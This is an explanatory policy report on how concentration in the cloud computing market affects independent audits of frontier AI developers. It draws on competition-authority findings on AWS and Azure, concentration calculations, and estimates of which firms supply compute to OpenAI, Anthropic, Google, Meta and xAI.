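# What cloud market concentration means for independent auditing of frontier AI models

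## What does an independent auditor of a frontier model need, and where do cloud firms come in?

A few companies rent out much of the computing power that developers use to build the most advanced AI models. This concentration could help or hinder outside bodies that want to check the developers' claims about safety and security.

Frontier models are general-purpose AI models at or near the current limit of capability, such as those behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. Making one takes a great deal of compute, the computing power used to train, run or test a model. Training adjusts the model's internal numbers, called weights, until it performs well. Answering users' questions with the finished model also takes compute. Training and answering both happen in data centres, which at the frontier hold tens of thousands of specialised AI chips.

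Building a data centre costs so much upfront that many developers rent computing power instead, as *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024), a paper on using cloud firms to help regulate AI, explains. Under this arrangement, called "infrastructure as a service", a cloud provider owns and maintains the machines, and the customer decides what to run on them. The largest providers, known as hyperscalers, are chiefly Amazon Web Services (AWS), Microsoft Azure and Google Cloud, whose position has drawn the attention of competition authorities in the US and the UK. Neoclouds such as CoreWeave are newer and mainly rent out AI chips. Some developers also use data centres they own or control, which is called self-supply. Meta, for instance, supplies most of its own compute.

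### What counts as an independent audit

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) gives the fullest definition of a frontier AI audit. A third party with deep and secure access to non-public information rigorously verifies a developer's safety and security claims, and evaluates its systems and practices against relevant standards. In the paper, verifying means confirming that a specific claim is true, such as a figure for the compute used in training, and evaluating means measuring or analysing the properties of a model or of the organisation that runs it.

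Because an audit in this sense requires non-public information, probing a chatbot through an ordinary subscription doesn't count, though it can produce useful research. An auditor who closely examines only a company's flagship product could still misjudge the company, because it may be running a riskier model internally. Brundage and colleagues therefore want auditors to examine a developer's models and systems, its governance, and its computing hardware, including how much it has and what it uses it for. Cloud firms are relevant mainly to the hardware part.

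This definition is a proposal from people with a stake in it. Fortune (2026) reported that Miles Brundage, formerly OpenAI's policy chief, published the paper alongside the launch of AVERI, a nonprofit that campaigns for such audits. Several of the paper's 48 authors work for organisations that already assess AI models. But the definition is more precise than any rival, and its main elements come from fields such as financial auditing and aviation safety.

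A developer's own safety tests fall outside the definition, however good they are. The staff who run them have all the access they could want, but they work for a company that also wants to ship the product. Brundage and colleagues say the same of internal audit departments. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) says outside assessment could reduce conflicts of interest and widen expertise. It also warns that evaluations that reliably measure what assessors want to know are still very hard to build, and independence does not make them easier to build.

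Governments also test models. The UK's AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation have examined models before release and found problems that the developers then addressed. Brundage and colleagues would still leave most auditing to private bodies. They doubt that governments can hire and keep enough specialists or match the industry's pace, and they would rather not put all power over AI oversight in one institution. In their proposal, governments would set minimum standards, accredit auditors and punish negligent ones. They also list government entities among the possible providers of audits, so the division of roles is not entirely clear.

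Government monitoring of cloud customers is different from independent auditing. One form of monitoring is a know-your-customer (KYC) rule, which requires cloud providers to verify their customers' identities, keep records and report some customers. Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed in 2023 and President Trump later revoked, sought to make US providers identify their foreign customers and report when those customers trained highly capable models.

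The US now also uses chip licensing to control whom cloud firms can serve. Under a rule in force since 19 November 2026, a firm needs a licence to supply advanced AI chips if it knows they will go into a data centre that provides "significant" compute to companies based in China or certain other countries. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives the threshold as 12 million units of total processing performance, a measure of combined chip capacity. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) says the rule is meant to stop foreign firms from getting round export restrictions by renting chips abroad, and the licence requirement does not depend on whether a model is safe.

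### Four levels of assurance

Two honest audits can deserve very different amounts of trust. Brundage and colleagues try to make the difference explicit with a scale of four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which the table summarizes. An API is the interface through which software queries a model. Black-box access lets the auditor see only a model's answers. White-box access also includes its internals, such as its weights and activations (the numbers it computes on the way to an answer). Grey-box access lies in between.

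| Level | Duration | Main access | Example conclusion | What the auditor cannot detect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | A few weeks to a few months | Black-box API access to several versions of a model; limited internal information | Three weeks of testing turned up no evidence that the system can reliably assist novel cyberattacks | Abilities that take sophisticated methods to draw out; gaps between documents and practice; undisclosed systems; deliberate concealment |
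| AAL-2, moderate | Months at least | Grey-box access; compute allocation records; safety documents; interviews across the company | The auditor reproduced the company's own capability tests and confirmed that it followed its release procedure | Problems in areas the auditor did not sample; undisclosed training runs; sophisticated fraud |
| AAL-3, high | Several years | White-box access to all models; detailed compute accounting; continuous monitoring; authority to examine anything | No undisclosed training run exceeded an agreed size | Sabotaged monitoring; collusion among several parties; a compromised hardware supply chain |
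| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | Tamper-evident logs across all infrastructure; hardware checks; short-notice inspections | The company kept to agreed limits on dangerous fine-tuning, even allowing for attempts at evasion | Wholly new evasion techniques; unknown flaws in well-studied cryptography |

Up to AAL-2, an auditor can catch mistakes and sloppiness but has to assume that the developer is not actively lying. The important change starts at AAL-3, where the auditor also tries to catch lies. One obvious lie would be to hide a large training run. To rule that out, the auditor needs compute accounting, a record of how much computing power the developer used and for what. If the developer rents its machines, the cloud firm has some of that record too.

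AAL-4 involves cloud firms more directly because it calls for short-notice inspections of physical facilities and destructive testing of sample hardware. A developer that rents computing capacity cannot grant either on its own, because it doesn't own the buildings or the chips.

Brundage and colleagues estimate, "with very high uncertainty", that an AAL-1 audit might cost $300,000 to $600,000 and an AAL-2 audit $1 million or more, while an audit at AAL-3 or AAL-4 could reach several million dollars a year. These sums are large for a nonprofit auditor but small for a frontier developer, because the computing jobs that Heim and colleagues want regulators to watch cost tens to hundreds of millions of dollars each.

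The January 2026 paper described AAL-1 as achievable and already reached by a few pilots, including the nonprofit evaluator METR's review of an Anthropic risk report. It projected that AAL-2 would become possible by the middle of 2026 if there was investment in methods and in protecting trade secrets. AAL-3 looked very difficult and AAL-4 infeasible at the time, with hoped-for dates of early 2027 for AAL-3 and late 2027 for AAL-4. The paper recommended AAL-1 as a minimum for all frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers.

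In September 2026, the heads of several frontier companies promised to host embedded assessments, in which outside evaluators get much the same access to internal systems, staff and documents as an employee. GovAI's *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, published that month, contrasts this with the usual method of testing a model through an external interface before release. OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors on 16 November. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the choice of assessors but argued that the terms fell short of the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had pledged. Employee-level access would take evaluators well past AAL-1, but it would not by itself give them an independent record of compute.

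### What an auditor needs

An auditor needs permission, information, compute, money and independence, and cloud firms matter to some of these much more than to others.

Permission comes mostly from the developer, and in the US granting it is largely voluntary. On 29 September 2026 six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which now owns the developer xAI) signed a voluntary accord at the White House. It commits each of them to work with an "independent external auditor" who will assess whether its internal controls are working, according to Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026) in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*. The companies have since agreed to hire their auditors by 31 December, but the auditors have no deadline for finishing, according to Stan (2026) in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model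 safety’*. Microsoft and Amazon attended the September meeting but did not sign, according to Stan (2026) in *‘This is a start’*, so Google is the only one of the three main hyperscalers to have made the pledge. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI goes further on paper, asking developers of models that could pose systemic risks to give external evaluators free access for testing.

An auditor needs more information at higher assurance levels, ranging from a model's answers to its weights, and from an organisation chart to the minutes of safety decisions. Only the developer has most of this information. A cloud provider has billing data and hardware readings, which Heim and colleagues think are probably enough to tell whether a customer is training a large model and how much compute the training used. Without direct access to the customer's code and data, the provider cannot currently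 tell what data went into the training or whether the customer ran a particular safety test, and many of the questions an auditor most wants to answer are of this kind.

Auditors use compute to run evaluations, often many at once, and to repeat them when a result looks odd. At AAL-1 this need is probably modest, since the developer's machines do the heavy computation when an auditor queries a model through an API. For white-box work, somebody has to provide hardware on which the auditor can run, modify and inspect the model, and Brundage and colleagues want the developer to be unable to watch the tests run there. Secure enclaves, hardware-protected areas whose contents the machine's operator cannot see, may eventually make this routine. So far Anthropic and the UK institute have tried them only on small systems that were not in commercial use.

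The party most willing to pay for an audit is usually the company being audited, which can compromise the auditor's independence. In other industries, an auditor's independence comes into question when one client supplies more than 10% or 15% of its fees. An AI auditor could easily exceed that threshold because there are so few frontier developers. Brundage and colleagues call for new payment models and would require someone other than the developer to fund audits at AAL-3. The AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter with more than 100 signatories, asks that frontier companies neither own nor govern the evaluators, have no other significant business with them, and never make payment depend on the findings.

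Suppose an auditor of Google's Gemini rents chips from Google Cloud. Is that "significant commercial business"? Renting at list price looks fairly harmless, since the auditor is paying Google. A large discount or a grant of free computing time looks much worse, because the auditor would then have something to lose.

### Three positions, two hypotheses

A cloud firm can be connected to an audit in three ways. As the developer's supplier, it hosts the work being audited, holds records of that work and could in principle cut it off. As the auditor's supplier, it sets the price and terms of the auditor's compute. As an investor in the developer or a rival to it, the firm gains or loses from what the auditor finds.

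The same company can be a developer's cloud supplier, its competitor and its auditor's cloud supplier. Google Cloud supplies Anthropic, and Google competes with Anthropic through Gemini. An auditor examining Anthropic could easily be a Google Cloud customer too. When a developer supplies its own computing, no outside firm can confirm or contradict its account of that computing.

Whether concentration helps or hinders depends on which of these positions matters most. Under the chokepoint hypothesis, it is supplying the developer. Frontier training needs huge data centres, and if only a few firms run them, a government can watch many developers by dealing with a handful of companies. Heim and colleagues see four roles for such firms: securing models against theft, keeping records, verifying what customers do, and enforcing rules by restricting access to compute. They note that airlines and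 banks already check identities and turn some customers away on the state's behalf. They also argue that rules aimed at the few customers running enormous jobs would not affect other customers. Cloud firms could give auditors evidence about training that does not come from the developer, and this evidence is easier to collect from five large firms with mature record-keeping than from fifty small ones.

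The dependence hypothesis is that concentration could weaken auditors even while it makes the state's job easier. If few firms sell the compute that auditors need, auditors may pay more for it or accept worse terms. The seller may also own part of the developer under audit, which gives it a reason to provide evidence that favors the developer, or build a competing model, which gives it a reason to do the opposite. An auditor that can't rent compute elsewhere has little leverage over such a firm.

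Both hypotheses could be true, since one is mainly about what governments can see and the other about what auditors can do. Heim and colleagues present the chokepoint argument as a case for informing governments. Under a KYC rule, the provider learns who the customer is and an official receives the report, but by default the auditor receives nothing. An auditor can use the report only if a regulator with the legal power to share it does so, or if the developer authorises its cloud provider to confirm the figures.

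## How concentrated is the cloud market, according to competition authorities?

The chokepoint hypothesis and the dependence hypothesis both assume that only a few firms sell cloud computing. Two European authorities have examined that assumption. The UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) decided in July 2025 that competition in cloud services was not working well, and the European Commission imposed special duties on Amazon's and Microsoft's clouds in December 2026. Both authorities studied whether ordinary business customers get a fair deal, rather than how easily a government could watch an AI developer or an auditor could rent a few chips, so only some of their findings apply to auditing.

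### What the CMA found

The CMA's final decision, *Cloud services market investigation* (2025), covers infrastructure as a service and platform as a service, which adds tools for building and running applications. UK customers spent £10.5 billion on these services in 2024, and that spending had grown by nearly 30% a year since 2020.

The infrastructure layer is more concentrated than platform services. Microsoft and AWS each held 30–40% of infrastructure in 2024, Google held 5–10%, and every other provider held less. In platform services, Microsoft had 20–30%, AWS 10–20% and Google 5–10%. The CMA published ranges instead of exact shares, and they cover the European Economic Area (the EU, Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway) as well as the UK. Ofcom, the communications regulator that referred the market to the CMA, had earlier studied the UK alone. It used its legal powers to ask 11 companies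 for their revenue from each of their public cloud services, according to its *Cloud services market study annexes*.

A firm can gain a high market share by offering a better service, so high shares alone don't prove that competition is weak. The CMA therefore also examined what the largest providers earn from cloud services worldwide. Its *Appendix E Profitability analysis* reports that, for several years, Microsoft and AWS had earned returns substantially above their cost of capital, which is roughly the return investors demand for the risk they take.

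Profits like these should attract rivals and then shrink if a market is easy to enter, but the CMA thinks the cloud market is hard to enter. Data centres, networks and servers are expensive, and a firm that fails cannot get most of the money back. Larger providers also have lower average costs, and customers like a provider with a wide range of services. Data on capacity and new customers suggested that the two leaders would stay ahead.

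The evidence on prices is weaker. Some prices had risen and others had fallen, and customers credited the providers with quality and innovation. The best-known number in the decision, £500 million a year in extra costs to UK customers, is an illustration in a footnote, not a measured harm. The CMA assumed that prices were 5% above the competitive level, which would mean customers paid £10.5 billion for services that should have cost £10 billion. With a 10% markup, the same calculation gives about £955 million.

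Fewer than 1% of customers switch provider in a year. That could mean that customers are trapped or that they are content. The CMA argues that many are trapped by egress fees and technical differences between providers. Egress fees, which providers charge for moving data out of their systems, weigh most on small customers and on those with a lot of stored data. Because each provider designs its services differently, a customer who moves also has to rework software and retrain staff. Some customers use several clouds at once, but this is uncommon among small and medium-sized ones, and the large ones still spend most of their money with one main provider.

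The CMA's third complaint concerns only Microsoft. Many businesses depend on Microsoft software, including Windows Server and the database program SQL Server, and some want to run it on a rival's cloud. The CMA found that Microsoft can charge AWS and Google more for some of these products than it charges some of its own cloud customers for the finished service. Microsoft withholds other products from the two companies, and customers usually can't use licences they already own on either company's cloud. AWS and Google stay in business but compete less effectively, which economists call partial foreclosure.

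The CMA found no harm in two other practices: committed spend agreements, in which a customer promises to spend a certain amount with one provider, and cloud credits, which are free or discounted usage that providers offer to win customers. It warned that cloud credits could become harmful if they grew.

ITPro's *‘Misses the mark’: Microsoft, AWS hit out at CMA cloud competition report* reported that both companies criticised the decision. CISPE (2025), a trade association of European cloud firms, objected for a different reason. It said the CMA had treated the matter as a dispute among hyperscalers and had spared Google further scrutiny, although Google "still dwarfs any European provider".

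### How the Commission reached AWS and Azure

The EU's Digital Markets Act (DMA) places special duties on "gatekeepers", large companies whose services businesses rely on to reach their customers. Amazon and Microsoft were already gatekeepers for other services. On 8 December 2026 the Commission added AWS and Azure, the first cloud services to come under the law, and gave the companies six months to comply.

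According to *AWS and Azure Face Scrutiny as EU Extends DMA Oversight to Cloud* (Kirkwood, 2026), a company normally becomes a gatekeeper by meeting numerical thresholds. It needs annual turnover of at least €7.5 billion in each of the last three financial years, or an average market value of at least €75 billion in the last financial year. Its service must also have had at least 45 million monthly end users and 10,000 yearly business users in the EU for three years.

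Amazon and Microsoft are certainly big enough, but their cloud users are hard to count. A social network can count the people who log in, but a cloud provider sells mainly through contracts with organisations, and it is hard to say how many individuals use the service under each contract. If a hospital runs its booking system on AWS, for example, it is unclear whether every patient counts as an AWS user.

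The DMA also allows the Commission to investigate a company that misses the numerical thresholds and designate it on broader grounds, such as its size, its customers' switching costs and the way its businesses reinforce one another. The Commission opened such investigations into AWS and Azure in November 2025, with help from the Dutch competition authority, and consulted cloud customers, rival providers and software vendors.

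The European Commission's *Commission designates Amazon's and Microsoft's cloud services under the Digital Markets Act* reports that AWS and Azure are the two largest cloud providers in the EU and have led the market for nearly two decades. Businesses in fields such as travel, healthcare and finance need them to run digital services for consumers. The Commission found that their scale and breadth make customers dependent on them, that proprietary technical features make it hard to leave, and that heavy investment in AI services strengthens both their market position and this dependence.

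The Commission agrees with the CMA about switching and about how durable the leaders' position is. Their agreement lends some support to both findings because the two authorities applied different legal tests, although they studied the same companies and many of the same customers. The Commission's announcement includes no market shares or analysis of profits, so the CMA's decision is still the better evidence of how concentrated the market is.

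The CMA and the European Commission seem further apart on AI. In July 2025 the CMA concluded that AI had not yet changed competition in cloud services much and played a limited role in customers' choice of provider. Eleven months later, the European Commission's *Commission reaches preliminary position that Amazon's and Microsoft's market leading cloud services* (2026) called the two firms' AI tools and partnerships "a decisive factor in cloud procurement". Timing may explain part of the gap, since the CMA expected AI to become more important to customers. The Commission's final announcement was also milder than its preliminary one, describing AI services only as "increasingly relevant" to businesses.

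### The companies' objections

Amazon will challenge its EU gatekeeper designation in court, and Microsoft has criticised regulators for ignoring Google Cloud's growing power, according to *Amazon and Microsoft ordered to comply with EU’s Big Tech gatekeeper rules* (Foo, 2026).

Before the decision, Amazon's *Why applying the DMA to cloud would regulate away EU competitiveness* argued that a cloud provider is not a gateway. A search engine or an app store decides which businesses a consumer sees, whereas AWS rents out computing and storage and, according to Amazon, cannot see what its customers offer their own users. Many customers use AWS only for internal work such as accounting, which involves no consumers.

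Amazon's objection is serious because a travel site that runs on AWS still finds its customers through search engines and advertising. AWS is a gateway only in the sense that the site would go offline without it. But the DMA expressly lists cloud computing among the services it covers, and listing it would be pointless if Amazon's argument held for every cloud provider. The EU courts will have to decide what a service must do to count as a "gateway".

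Amazon's evidence of competition is less convincing. It cites a Deloitte figure that more than 70% of European customers use more than one cloud. That is compatible with the CMA's finding that large customers concentrate their spending on one main provider, because a company that spends 95% of its cloud budget with AWS and 5% with Google counts as using two. Amazon also points out that it has waived egress fees since 2024 for customers who leave entirely. The waiver doesn't cover customers who stay and also use a second cloud, though Amazon lets every customer move 100 gigabytes a month for free.

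The CMA has not decided whether to designate AWS under the UK's equivalent of the DMA. Its inquiry group recommended investigations that could lead to designation, but in March 2026 its board chose not to open them for the time being, according to Macfarlanes' *CMA decision to shelve cloud services SMS investigations raises questions*. Amazon also claims that the CMA "decided not to designate AWS" and that this reflects how competitive the sector is, but the CMA's finding that competition is not working well still stands.

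Microsoft conceded more in its reply. It argued that Google is growing faster than either designated company and that leaving out Google Cloud and Gemini could distort competition, according to *EU Names AWS and Azure Cloud Gatekeepers* (Faisal, 2026). Both claims could be true without changing Azure's size. The CMA did find that Google's share had grown since 2020, but from a low base. For AI auditing, though, Google's absence from the designations matters more than its market share suggests, because Google both builds frontier models and rents computing power to a rival developer.

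### One index, several answers

Competition authorities often summarise concentration with the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, which is the sum of every firm's squared market share:

H = s₁² + s₂² + … + sₙ²

With shares in percentages, a monopoly scores 100² = 10,000 and a market with ten equal-sized firms scores 10 × 10² = 1,000. Squaring the shares gives large firms much more weight than small ones. Dividing 10,000 by the index gives the number of equal-sized firms that would produce the same score.

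Faisal gives worldwide shares for the first quarter of 2026, from the data company Statista: 28% for AWS, 21% for Microsoft and 14% for Google. Squared, these shares contribute 784 + 441 + 196 = 1,421 points. Other firms share the remaining 37%, but their sizes are unknown. If they are all tiny, the index is about 1,421. The index is highest if the 37% belongs to as few firms as possible. None can be larger than Google, which is third, so the extreme case is two firms with 14% and one with 9%. They would add 196 + 196 + 81 = 473 points, for a total of 1,894.

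The same method, applied to the CMA's ranges for infrastructure, gives a result between 1,825 and 3,400. In the lowest case, Microsoft and AWS have 30% each and Google has 5% (900 + 900 + 25). In the highest case, the three have 40%, 40% and 10%, and one other firm has the remaining 10% (1,600 + 1,600 + 100 + 100).

| Market | Lowest index | Highest index | Equivalent number of equal firms |
|---|---|---|---|
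| Cloud services, worldwide, early 2026 | 1,421 | 1,894 | 5.3 to 7.0 |
| Cloud infrastructure, UK and EEA, 2024 | 1,825 | 3,400 | 2.9 to 5.5 |
| Cloud platforms, UK and EEA, 2024 | 525 | 1,800 | 5.6 to 19.0 |

Under the 2023 US merger guidelines, a market is highly concentrated when its index is above 1,800. By that standard, European cloud infrastructure is highly concentrated even in the lowest case, while European platform services are not, even in the highest. The worldwide market could fall on either side. The previous guidelines set the threshold at 2,500, which would make the classification of European infrastructure uncertain as well. These thresholds are only a rough yardstick here because they are meant for judging mergers, and authorities also consider how much a merger would raise the index.

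The choice of market matters at least as much as the choice of threshold. Amazon notes that 85% of global IT spending still goes on customers' own premises. If all IT spending counted as a single market and the other 15% were all cloud, AWS's 28% share of the cloud would become about 4% of that market, and the three hyperscalers together would contribute some 32 points to the index. That market is too wide to be useful, because a company that needs computing next week can't build a data centre by then. The whole cloud market, which includes storage, databases and web hosting, may also be too wide, though less obviously, for an AI auditor who needs specialised chips.

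### Renting AI chips is a different business

The CMA treats "accelerated compute" (computing on specialised chips such as those used for AI) separately from ordinary cloud infrastructure, and found that the two are not substitutes. Developers can't train a frontier model on ordinary servers, and it makes little sense for a retailer to run its stock database on AI chips. Accelerated compute also has different buyers, who are few and mainly AI developers.

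The GW Competition & Innovation Lab's *The Regulation of the Cloud Market in the UK* objected that the CMA had excluded accelerated compute from its analysis, and so had missed a shift that was drawing enormous investment into the industry. The CMA did consider the subject in its final decision, but mainly to assess whether AI was changing competition in the ordinary cloud market. It found that, for now, AI was not changing it much. Neither the summary of the CMA's decision nor the Commission's announcements give market shares for renting AI chips, so they are less help in judging how competitive that market is.

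Chip rental may be less concentrated than the general cloud. Amazon's list of new competitors in Europe includes the neoclouds CoreWeave, Lambda Labs and Nebius, which is evidence that newcomers can enter chip rental. If AI chips and ordinary servers are not substitutes, it is much weaker evidence for Amazon's broader claim that the whole cloud sector is open to newcomers. Newcomers to chip rental also have less need for the wide product range that protects the hyperscalers elsewhere, because some customers only want chips.

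The UK's Competition and Markets Authority found that Microsoft, AWS and Google are strong in accelerated compute and that other cloud providers are "significantly weaker". AI data centres also require huge upfront investment. The three companies have partnerships with AI developers, which may bring them business that smaller providers cannot win.

How concentrated the market is probably depends on the size of the order. A developer that wants tens of thousands of connected chips for a training run can choose among very few sellers, while an auditor that wants one eight-chip server for a month can choose among many more. If so, the chokepoint hypothesis could be plausible for developers even though auditors have a fair choice of suppliers. No authority has measured concentration separately for the two kinds of order.

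### Which findings matter to an auditor who rents computing

The findings on switching are the most relevant to AI auditors. Most auditors are small organisations, and the CMA found that small customers are the least likely to use several clouds. An auditor that builds its testing software around one provider's proprietary tools will face the same cost of moving as any other business.

Microsoft's licensing terms matter much less, because they raise the cost of running Windows Server or SQL Server on a rival's cloud, and AI testing mostly uses Linux and open-source software. The Commission's gateway finding hardly applies either, because an auditor is not trying to reach consumers. The high profits of Microsoft and AWS come from their cloud businesses as a whole, so we can't tell from them whether an hour on an AI chip is overpriced.

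The CMA considers that cloud credits do not currently harm competition among providers, but a grant of credits could still compromise an auditor's independence.

Egress fees matter more for some kinds of audit than for others. An auditor who questions a model through an API collects mostly text, and the 100 gigabytes that AWS lets customers move out free each month can hold about 100 billion characters. White-box work can produce far more data. For a hypothetical model with 100 layers, 10,000 activations per layer and two bytes per activation, recording every activation for a single token (a word or piece of a word) would take two megabytes. An auditor who saved everything would use up the monthly allowance after 50,000 tokens, which is less text than a short novel.

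## How much frontier AI runs on the big clouds?

The chokepoint hypothesis depends on frontier developers renting their compute from a few outside firms, but they get only about half of it that way. OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all of theirs, while Google, Meta and xAI mostly use data centres that they or their parent companies own.

The estimate of one half is based on figures from Epoch AI, a research group that estimates developers' compute from company disclosures, reported spending and electrical power. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) counts in "H100 equivalents", the number of Nvidia H100s (a common AI chip) that would have the same capacity. At the end of 2025, OpenAI had access to about 1.74 million, Google DeepMind 1.58 million, Anthropic 1.19 million, Meta's AI lab 1 million and xAI 0.62 million. The two renters, OpenAI and Anthropic, therefore had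 2.93 million of the 6.13 million total, or 48%.

The figure for Google DeepMind is particularly uncertain, because Google also uses its chips for advertising, search and cloud customers. The lab may have had between 1 million and 2.5 million. If the other figures stay the same, the renters' share is 53% at the low end of that range and 41% at the high end.

### Who supplies whom

Most of the suppliers in the table come from Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* and *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026). Sizes in megawatts (MW) are the power a site's computing equipment can draw.

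| Developer | Whose data centres it uses | Largest known contracts or sites | Does an outside firm supply most of its compute? |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Microsoft, Oracle, CoreWeave | Commitments of about $750 billion in total; Oracle's site at Abilene, Texas (824 MW) | Yes |
| Anthropic | Amazon, Google, Microsoft, SpaceX, CoreWeave; its own leased sites are planned | Google, at least $121.3 billion; SpaceX, up to $120.5 billion; Amazon, at least $110.0 billion; Microsoft, at least $44.9 billion | Yes |
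| Google | Its own, plus some from SpaceX | Owns about a quarter of the world's AI compute | No |
| Meta | Its own, plus some from Google and CoreWeave | Prometheus (676 MW) | No |
| xAI | Those of SpaceX, its owner | Colossus 2 (1,246 MW) | No |
| Microsoft | Its own, plus some from neoclouds | Fairwater Atlanta (636 MW) | No |
| Amazon | Its own | New Carlisle (1,037 MW), built for Anthropic | No |
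| Chinese developers | Mostly sites in China, plus an unknown amount rented abroad | Huawei's Horinger site, with about 7% of the compute of Colossus 2 | Varies |

Anthropic's contracts are the best documented, because the company is preparing to go public and must tell investors what it owes. Its filing of 2 November 2026 lists $895.4 billion in future commitments, mostly for computing and infrastructure. Minimum payments to Google, Amazon and Microsoft make up $276.2 billion of this, or about 31% (Sean, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds*). Anthropic owes those sums whether or not it uses the capacity, though it can cancel any capacity that Microsoft fails to deliver. An amendment eight days later raised the total to $900.9 billion (EconoTimes, 2026, *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045*).

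The 31% understates Google's part because the filing's table of obligations leaves out the $125 billion to $150 billion that Anthropic expects to spend on more of Google's AI chips (TPUs) from 2028 to 2031. Even so, the three hyperscalers' share is surprisingly low, given that Anthropic relied mainly on two of them in 2025.

The largest newcomer is SpaceX. Forlini (2026), in *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*, reports that Anthropic and SpaceX made a series of deals between May and October 2026, worth up to $120.5 billion through 2029. The first was an agreement for Anthropic to pay $1.25 billion a month, which either side could end on 90 days' notice, according to the SpaceX filing that Willison (2026) quotes. Anthropic's contract with Google runs to 2033 and its contract with Amazon to 2036. A government writing a reporting rule today could therefore expect Google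 and Amazon to be supplying Anthropic well into the 2030s, but would be much less sure of SpaceX.

Contract size doesn't reliably show where training happens. Google's minimum is larger than Amazon's, yet Anthropic's funding announcement calls AWS its "primary cloud provider and training partner". For OpenAI, only a rough total of $750 billion in commitments is available, from *AI* (Parekh, 2026), a newsletter post about the two companies' spending.

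### Seven firms, five of them developers

Seven companies own nearly all the data centres used by the US developers in the table: Amazon, CoreWeave, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Oracle and SpaceX. A rule would need to cover all seven to have a good chance of catching every frontier training run in the US, because a developer with several suppliers can choose where to train. It might also need to cover the neoclouds that lease capacity to Microsoft.

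A regulator can deal with seven firms, so this part of the chokepoint argument holds. But a rule for AWS, Azure and Google Cloud alone would miss a great deal. Epoch AI ranks Colossus 2, in Memphis, as the largest AI data centre, followed by New Carlisle, Abilene, Prometheus and Fairwater Atlanta. Each has a different owner. Together they can draw 4,419 MW, and Amazon's and Microsoft's sites account for 38% of that.

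Naming the sites in a rule would be a mistake, because their ranking depends on the estimate and will change as sites grow. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026), updated on 6 November, ranks New Carlisle first and lists Colossus 2 at only 946 MW. The largest planned site on that list is Microsoft's Fairwater campus in Wisconsin, which is not among the top five today but should reach about 2,263 MW in 2028.

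The larger difficulty is that five of the seven firms (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and SpaceX) have AI labs of their own. Those labs mostly run on the company's own machines, and no outside provider could report on that work. Only Oracle and CoreWeave supply frontier developers without also building rival models. Microsoft's and Amazon's labs may not matter much yet, since Epoch AI thinks they are well behind those of Google and Meta. But Google, Meta and SpaceX's xAI are three of the five US developers with the most compute.

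Even when developers rent their computing, no single provider sees all their work. Anthropic has built software that spreads its jobs over four families of chips and several clouds, partly to avoid depending on any one supplier. Amazon can count the chip-hours that Anthropic used at New Carlisle, but it cannot see what Anthropic did in Memphis. To check Anthropic's total, an auditor would have to add up records from at least five companies.

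### When the developer is its own provider

Heim and colleagues anticipated the problem of developers supplying their own compute. Under their scheme, a developer should not be able to escape the rules by calling its computing internal or by failing to identify itself as a customer. They prefer the term "compute provider" to "cloud" partly to include companies like Meta. Meta's data-centre division would have to treat Meta's AI lab like an outside customer, recording how much compute the lab used and reporting any job above the legal threshold.

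Without such a rule, a developer could avoid reporting by building data centers instead of renting them, which would be easiest for the richest developers. The rule would also create records that an auditor could ask to see, but it couldn't provide a second source to check them against. Oracle's bills might show that OpenAI's account of a training run is wrong, whereas only someone else at Meta could contradict Meta's account.

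Colossus 2 hosts both SpaceX's own lab and an outside tenant. In May 2026 SpaceX was training xAI's Grok 5 there and had also agreed to rent part of the site to Anthropic. SpaceX could confirm Anthropic's figures as an outsider, but nobody outside SpaceX could confirm xAI's. SpaceX bills Anthropic monthly, so it presumably already measures what its tenants use and could keep the same records for xAI with little extra effort.

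Outsiders can estimate a data center's power without the owner's help. Epoch AI does this using satellite images of cooling equipment, building permits and, where it can, the number and type of chips. It reports that about 80% of its estimates fall within a factor of 1.4 of the true value, which for Colossus 2 means a range of roughly 890 to 1,744 MW. An auditor could use such an estimate to reject a wildly false claim about how much hardware a developer has, but not to detect an omission of 200 MW.

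Knowing what hardware a developer has also gives an auditor little information about how it is used. Epoch AI calculates that a developer with 1 million H100 equivalents could train dozens of models on the scale of OpenAI's 2023 model GPT-4 at once. A single hidden run of that size would take up a few percent of the fleet, well within the error of any outside estimate. A run at today's frontier would be much larger and harder to hide. To find a hidden GPT-4-scale run, an auditor would need the detailed compute accounting that Brundage and colleagues reserve for AAL-3.

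### Is compute spreading out?

Ownership of AI chips became more concentrated in 2024 and 2025. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held 63% of the world's AI compute in early 2024 and 71% at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer* estimates that Google alone has about 25%, mostly in its own TPUs. These figures predate the big contracts of 2026, so they don't show whether the trend has since reversed.

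Some signs suggest that frontier AI developers are spreading their computing across more suppliers and sites. Anthropic has gone from two main suppliers to five. *OpenAI and Anthropic scramble for smaller data centers* (Uko, 2026) reports that both companies are looking for sites of only 20 to 30 MW while they wait for larger ones. Matching Colossus 2 would take 42 to 62 such sites, and a frontier training run needs a great many connected chips, so small sites are probably better suited to answering users' questions. Small sites are also hard to find from outside. Epoch AI generally tracks sites that will reach about 100 MW, and *US dominates world's largest AI data centers* (Liang, 2026) reports that the roughly 60 sites on Epoch's list in July 2026 made up about 27% of the world's AI compute.

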